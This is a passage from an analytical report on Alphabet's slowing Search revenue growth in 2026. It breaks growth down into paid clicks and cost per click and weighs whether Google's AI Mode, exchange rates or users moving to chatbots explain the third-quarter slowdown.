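Google's remedy was to show more ads. Schindler announced that Google would expand ads in AI Mode to markets outside the United States and was introducing multi-turn ads, which can appear during longer conversations. The Register described the expansion as worldwide, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Is AI Mode doomed?* that it covered ten more countries.

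The expansion came too late to help the third quarter. It should raise revenue wherever AI Mode previously had no ads, but ads alone do not close the monetization gap. AI Mode had ads in the United States throughout the quarter, and Google still reported lower monetization overall.

Schindler expected AI Mode to earn more over time but did not say when. Abu-Fadel concluded that Alphabet had not published enough data to show how quickly the gap might close. EconoTimes' *Google Executive Says Search Query Growth Hit Five-Year High in Q3* (2026) reported that Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said on 7 December that the company was putting user adoption ahead of immediate monetization and was testing ads for earlier-stage searches. Pichai had described the same order of priorities in July 2025.

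Ashkenazi expected the harder comparison to continue in the fourth quarter. Search had grown 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so if two-year growth stays at about 28%, one-year growth will fall to about 10%. Growth would have to be well below 10%, for reasons other than exchange rates, to suggest a growing loss from AI Mode.

### How investors and analysts responded

Alphabet's shares closed at $324.89 on 28 October, before the results, and fell about 10% in after-hours trading. The next day they closed at $283.82, down 12.6%, their worst day since trading began in 2004, Rijo reported. The fall erased nearly $500 billion of market value.

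Search was much more prominent in the explanations than it had been after the 7% fall in July. Forrester cited a CNBC report that Search revenue had missed forecasts for two quarters in a row. That makes it less likely that analysts kept quiet about Search on the July call because the figures had met their expectations.

But investors had other reasons to sell. Free cash flow was negative $9.07 billion, while analysts had expected about negative $2.7 billion. Earnings per share were $2.12 against forecasts of around $3.01, although Huamani attributed 55 cents of the difference to losses on Alphabet's investments. Forrester declined to say that investors had sold because they rejected Google's explanation for Search. Fund manager David Wagner thought the quarter showed that Alphabet could start taking the AI lead from Microsoft, but said the problem was everything else.

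Soon afterward, a rumor spread that Google was retreating from AI Mode. On 30 October a user had posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without the AI Mode button. Search Engine Roundtable covered the sighting but could not reproduce it, while some other outlets treated it as fact. The screenshot is very weak evidence of a change in strategy. Rijo pointed out that the same user still had AI Mode in other sessions and that Google had just expanded its ads.

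### What this means for the second quarter

The October results do not prove that AI Mode slowed Search growth in the second quarter. Schindler was explaining why growth fell from 17% to 12%, and Google never named AI Mode as a cause of the earlier fall from 19% to 17%.

AI Mode searches probably earned less in the second quarter too, since so few of them carried ads. But the lost revenue could slow growth only if it increased from the first quarter to the second. Excluding exchange-rate effects, Search revenue grew an estimated 16% in both quarters, so there is little sign that the loss increased. By the same method, growth fell three to four percentage points in the third quarter, which is the first evidence of a slowdown beyond exchange rates.

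However, the World Cup, which Schindler mentioned, may have temporarily raised second-quarter growth. If media and entertainment companies spent more on Search because of the tournament, the estimate of 16% includes that extra spending. If the World Cup added one point, for example, growth without it would have been about 15%, slightly lower than in the first quarter. AI Mode could have caused some of that underlying weakness, but Google has not said how much the World Cup added to Search revenue.

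## Whether searches, ad clicks or ad prices slowed

Alphabet's filings show that Search revenue growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026 because the price per click grew more slowly than in the first quarter, while growth in ad clicks was unchanged. Revenue growth slowed again in the third quarter because growth in clicks fell sharply, even though prices rose slightly faster.

### Clicks and prices over seven quarters

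Rijo noted that Alphabet left the click and price figures out of its October earnings release and published them in the 10-Q dated the same day. Alphabet counts a paid click when a user engages with an ad on Google's search pages or its other properties, including Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. Cost per click is Alphabet's revenue from clicks divided by the number of paid clicks. The company publishes only the percentage change in each measure, rounded to a whole number, and says it updates its counting methods from time to time.

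Click revenue is the number of clicks times their average price. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 8% and cost per click rose 4%, so revenue should have grown about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12), as it did.

| Quarter | Paid clicks | Cost per click | The two combined | Search and other revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | about +2% | about +8% | about +10% | +9.8% |
| April–June 2025 | +4% | +8% | +12.3% | +11.7% |
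| July–September 2025 | +7% | +7% | +14.5% | +14.5% |
| October–December 2025 | about +11% | about +5% | | +16.7% |
| January–March 2026 | +13% | +5% | +18.7% | +19.1% |
| April–June 2026 | +13% | +3% | +16.4% | +16.8% |
| July–September 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12.3% | +12.0% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates. Alphabet reported that clicks rose 3% and prices 8% in the first half of 2025, which implies increases of roughly 2% and 8% in the first quarter.

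The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 is rougher. Paid clicks rose 6% over the whole year, according to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), but only 4% over the first nine months, so they must have grown much faster in the fourth quarter. The best estimate is 11%, but because the reported figures are rounded, growth could have been anywhere from about 8% to 13%. The price estimate is the price growth that, combined with the estimated click growth, gives revenue growth of 16.7%.

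Search revenue growth accelerated from early 2025 to early 2026 entirely because ad clicks grew faster. Click growth rose from about 2% to 13%, while growth in ad prices fell from about 8% to 5%. Google was expanding AI Overviews and AI Mode at the same time, so AI answers did not stop ad clicks from growing faster. The figures cannot show whether clicks would have grown even more without AI answers.

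### The second-quarter slowdown came from prices

Click growth held steady in the second quarter, but ad price growth fell from 5% to 3%, enough to explain almost all of the slowdown in revenue growth.

Because the figures are rounded, click growth could have fallen by as much as one percentage point, from just under 13.5% to 12.5%. Even then, prices would account for more than half of the slowdown.

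Clicks were also being compared with a year-earlier quarter in which they had grown slightly faster. Over two years, they grew about 15% in the first quarter (1.02 × 1.13) and 17.5% in the second (1.04 × 1.13). The leap day in early 2024 accounts for about one point of that difference. Even allowing for it, there is no sign that click growth was weakening.

Exchange rates are the most likely reason that cost per click rose more slowly. Alphabet lists them among the influences on cost per click but not on paid clicks. Without their effect, Search revenue grew an estimated 15.8% in the first quarter and 16.0% in the second. Paid clicks grew 13% in both quarters, so cost per click without exchange-rate effects rose about 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.7% in the second, and its growth did not slow either.

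This is evidence that AI answers did not cause the second-quarter slowdown. If they had taken ad space or made people less likely to click on ads, the effect should have appeared mainly in the number of clicks, unless something else, such as AI Max, added enough clicks to offset it. AI could also have lowered ad prices, for example if fewer advertisers bid for ads in AI Mode, but the exchange-rate estimate leaves little of the price slowdown unexplained.

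### The third-quarter slowdown came from clicks

Clicks grew 13% in the first half of 2026 and 8% in the third quarter, while prices grew 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from clicks. Rijo's headline compared the 8% with 11% for the first nine months, which understates the drop because those nine months include the third quarter.

Part of the drop in click growth reflects a harder comparison with the year before. Alphabet reported that paid clicks grew 7% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 4% in the second. If two-year growth in clicks had stayed at 17.5%, clicks would have risen about 10% in the third quarter of 2026 instead of 8%. On this calculation, the harder comparison accounts for about three points of the five-point drop and leaves two unexplained. Because the calculation uses four rounded figures, the unexplained part could be anything from zero to almost four points.

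The split between clicks and prices also complicates Schindler's statement that exchange rates were the largest cause of the third-quarter slowdown. A stronger dollar lowers the dollar price of a foreign click, but cost per click rose slightly faster than in the second quarter, so something else must have more than offset the effect of exchange rates. Without currency effects, growth in cost per click rose from about 2.7% to about 4%.

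Schindler could still be right if click growth slowed for several separate reasons, each with a smaller effect than exchange rates. Two of his other reasons could have reduced clicks without any change in how people search. People have fewer ads to click on when retailers in Asia advertise less, or when media companies cut back after a big event.

The World Cup ran from 11 June to 19 July, according to PPC Land, so 20 of its 39 days fell in the second quarter and 19 in the third. Searches about the matches should therefore have helped both quarters about equally. This weakens the case for the World Cup as an explanation, although advertising before the tournament would have helped only the second quarter.

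The rise in prices suggests that advertisers had not lost interest in search ads generally. If they had, Google's auctions would have been less competitive, and prices should have weakened.

However, the average price can change even if no advertiser pays more or less per click. Suppose Google sells 100 clicks in the United States at $3 each and 100 in India at $0.50, for an average of $1.75. If the number of Indian clicks rises to 150, the average falls to $1.50, although neither country's price has changed. A shift from computers to phones, or from Search to Google Play, can have a similar effect. If the Asian retailers had been buying unusually cheap clicks, their withdrawal would have reduced the number of clicks and raised the average price.

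### Searches and ad clicks moved apart

Alphabet does not publish the number of searches, but its executives have discussed it on most earnings calls. In July 2025, Pichai said that total and commercial searches had both increased from a year earlier, MediaPost reported. Searches then grew faster in the third quarter of 2025, according to Gadget Hacks, a technology website. Google had its highest search use ever in the fourth quarter, according to Search Engine Journal, and reported another record in the first quarter of 2026. PPC Land reported that search use set a further record during the World Cup.

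| Quarter | Paid clicks | Google's description of search use |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | +4% | Higher than a year earlier |
| July–September 2025 | +7% | Growing faster than in the previous quarter |
| October–December 2025 | about +11% | Highest ever |
| January–March 2026 | +13% | Highest ever |
| April–June 2026 | +13% | Highest ever, during the World Cup |
| July–September 2026 | +8% | Fastest year-over-year growth in five years |

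The records are weak evidence about the growth rate, because a total that is still growing keeps setting records even if its growth slows. Total searches can also reach a record while some people replace ordinary searches with AI ones, so the first-quarter record does not by itself confirm Search Engine Journal's (2026) view that AI features were expanding search use rather than cannibalizing it.

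Pichai's October statement that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, reported by Xinhua, is more useful because it describes the growth rate. If he was right, searches were growing at least as fast as in the second quarter, while paid clicks were growing about five percentage points more slowly than in that quarter. Ad clicks per search must therefore have grown more slowly than before, or fallen.

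Which of the two happened depends on how fast searches grew, and Google has not said. The table shows three possible rates, assuming for simplicity that searches grew equally fast in both quarters.

| If searches grew by | Clicks per search, second quarter | Clicks per search, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.6% | +2.9% |
| 8% | +4.6% | 0% |
| 12% | +0.9% | −3.6% |

Clicks per search fell from a year earlier only if searches grew by more than 8%. In every row, the change between quarters is four to five points, and it would be larger if search growth sped up. Some paid clicks come from Gmail, Maps and Play, so a drop in advertising there could also make clicks per search look weaker than they were.

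This pattern fits the view that AI searches bring in less revenue than other searches. AI Mode answers rarely include ads, so they increase searches more than ad clicks.

But the total number of ad clicks also grew more slowly. AI Mode could have contributed only by replacing ordinary searches. The harder comparison and the loss of some advertisers could also have slowed growth in total clicks.

### Are people leaving Google for chatbots?

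Google said that the number of searches grew faster, so a large move to ChatGPT and other chatbots is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown. Such a move should have slowed both searches and ad clicks. The faster growth fits much better with people moving within Google, from ordinary search to AI Mode.

Google has an interest in saying that search use is strong, and its count of searches may not be comparable with earlier counts. Gadget Hacks noted that Google had not said whether it counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a separate search, or whether it counts searches that use images the same way as typed ones.

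Paid clicks are a better check because follow-up questions do not inflate them. They rose 8% in the third quarter, faster than in any of the first three quarters of 2025. If many people who click on ads had left, the rest would have had to click much more often to produce that growth.

However, the data company Datos and the research firm SparkToro found that US desktop searches per searcher fell about 20% in 2025, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Some of those searches may have gone to chatbots, but people may also have needed fewer searches because an AI Overview answered their first one. The figure covers only US desktop searches, while Alphabet attributes most of the growth in search use to phones. Searches per person can also fall while total searches rise if more people use search.

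Google was still a common place to look for products in early 2026. In a February survey, 71% of consumers said they had used it in the past month to search for products they wanted to buy, according to *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* (2026), by the market research company Forrester. This result doesn't show whether people were using Google less often than before.

A smaller loss to chatbots, concentrated in searches that lead to ad clicks, is harder to rule out. Suppose someone used to make ten Google searches a week, two of them for products, and clicked on one ad. That person now asks ChatGPT about products, makes the other eight searches on Google and adds five follow-up questions in AI Mode. If Google counts the follow-ups as searches, this person's searches have risen from ten to 13, while ad clicks have fallen from one to zero. Across many users, this would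 increase searches and reduce ad clicks per search, just as a shift to AI Mode would.

Growth in commercial searches would help distinguish the two explanations. Google said several times in 2025 and early 2026 that these searches were increasing, but the five-year high that Pichai announced in October was for searches overall. If commercial searches had slowed while the total sped up, that would suggest Google was losing shoppers to chatbots or other sites. If they had kept pace, the small number of ads in AI Mode would more likely explain the missing clicks.
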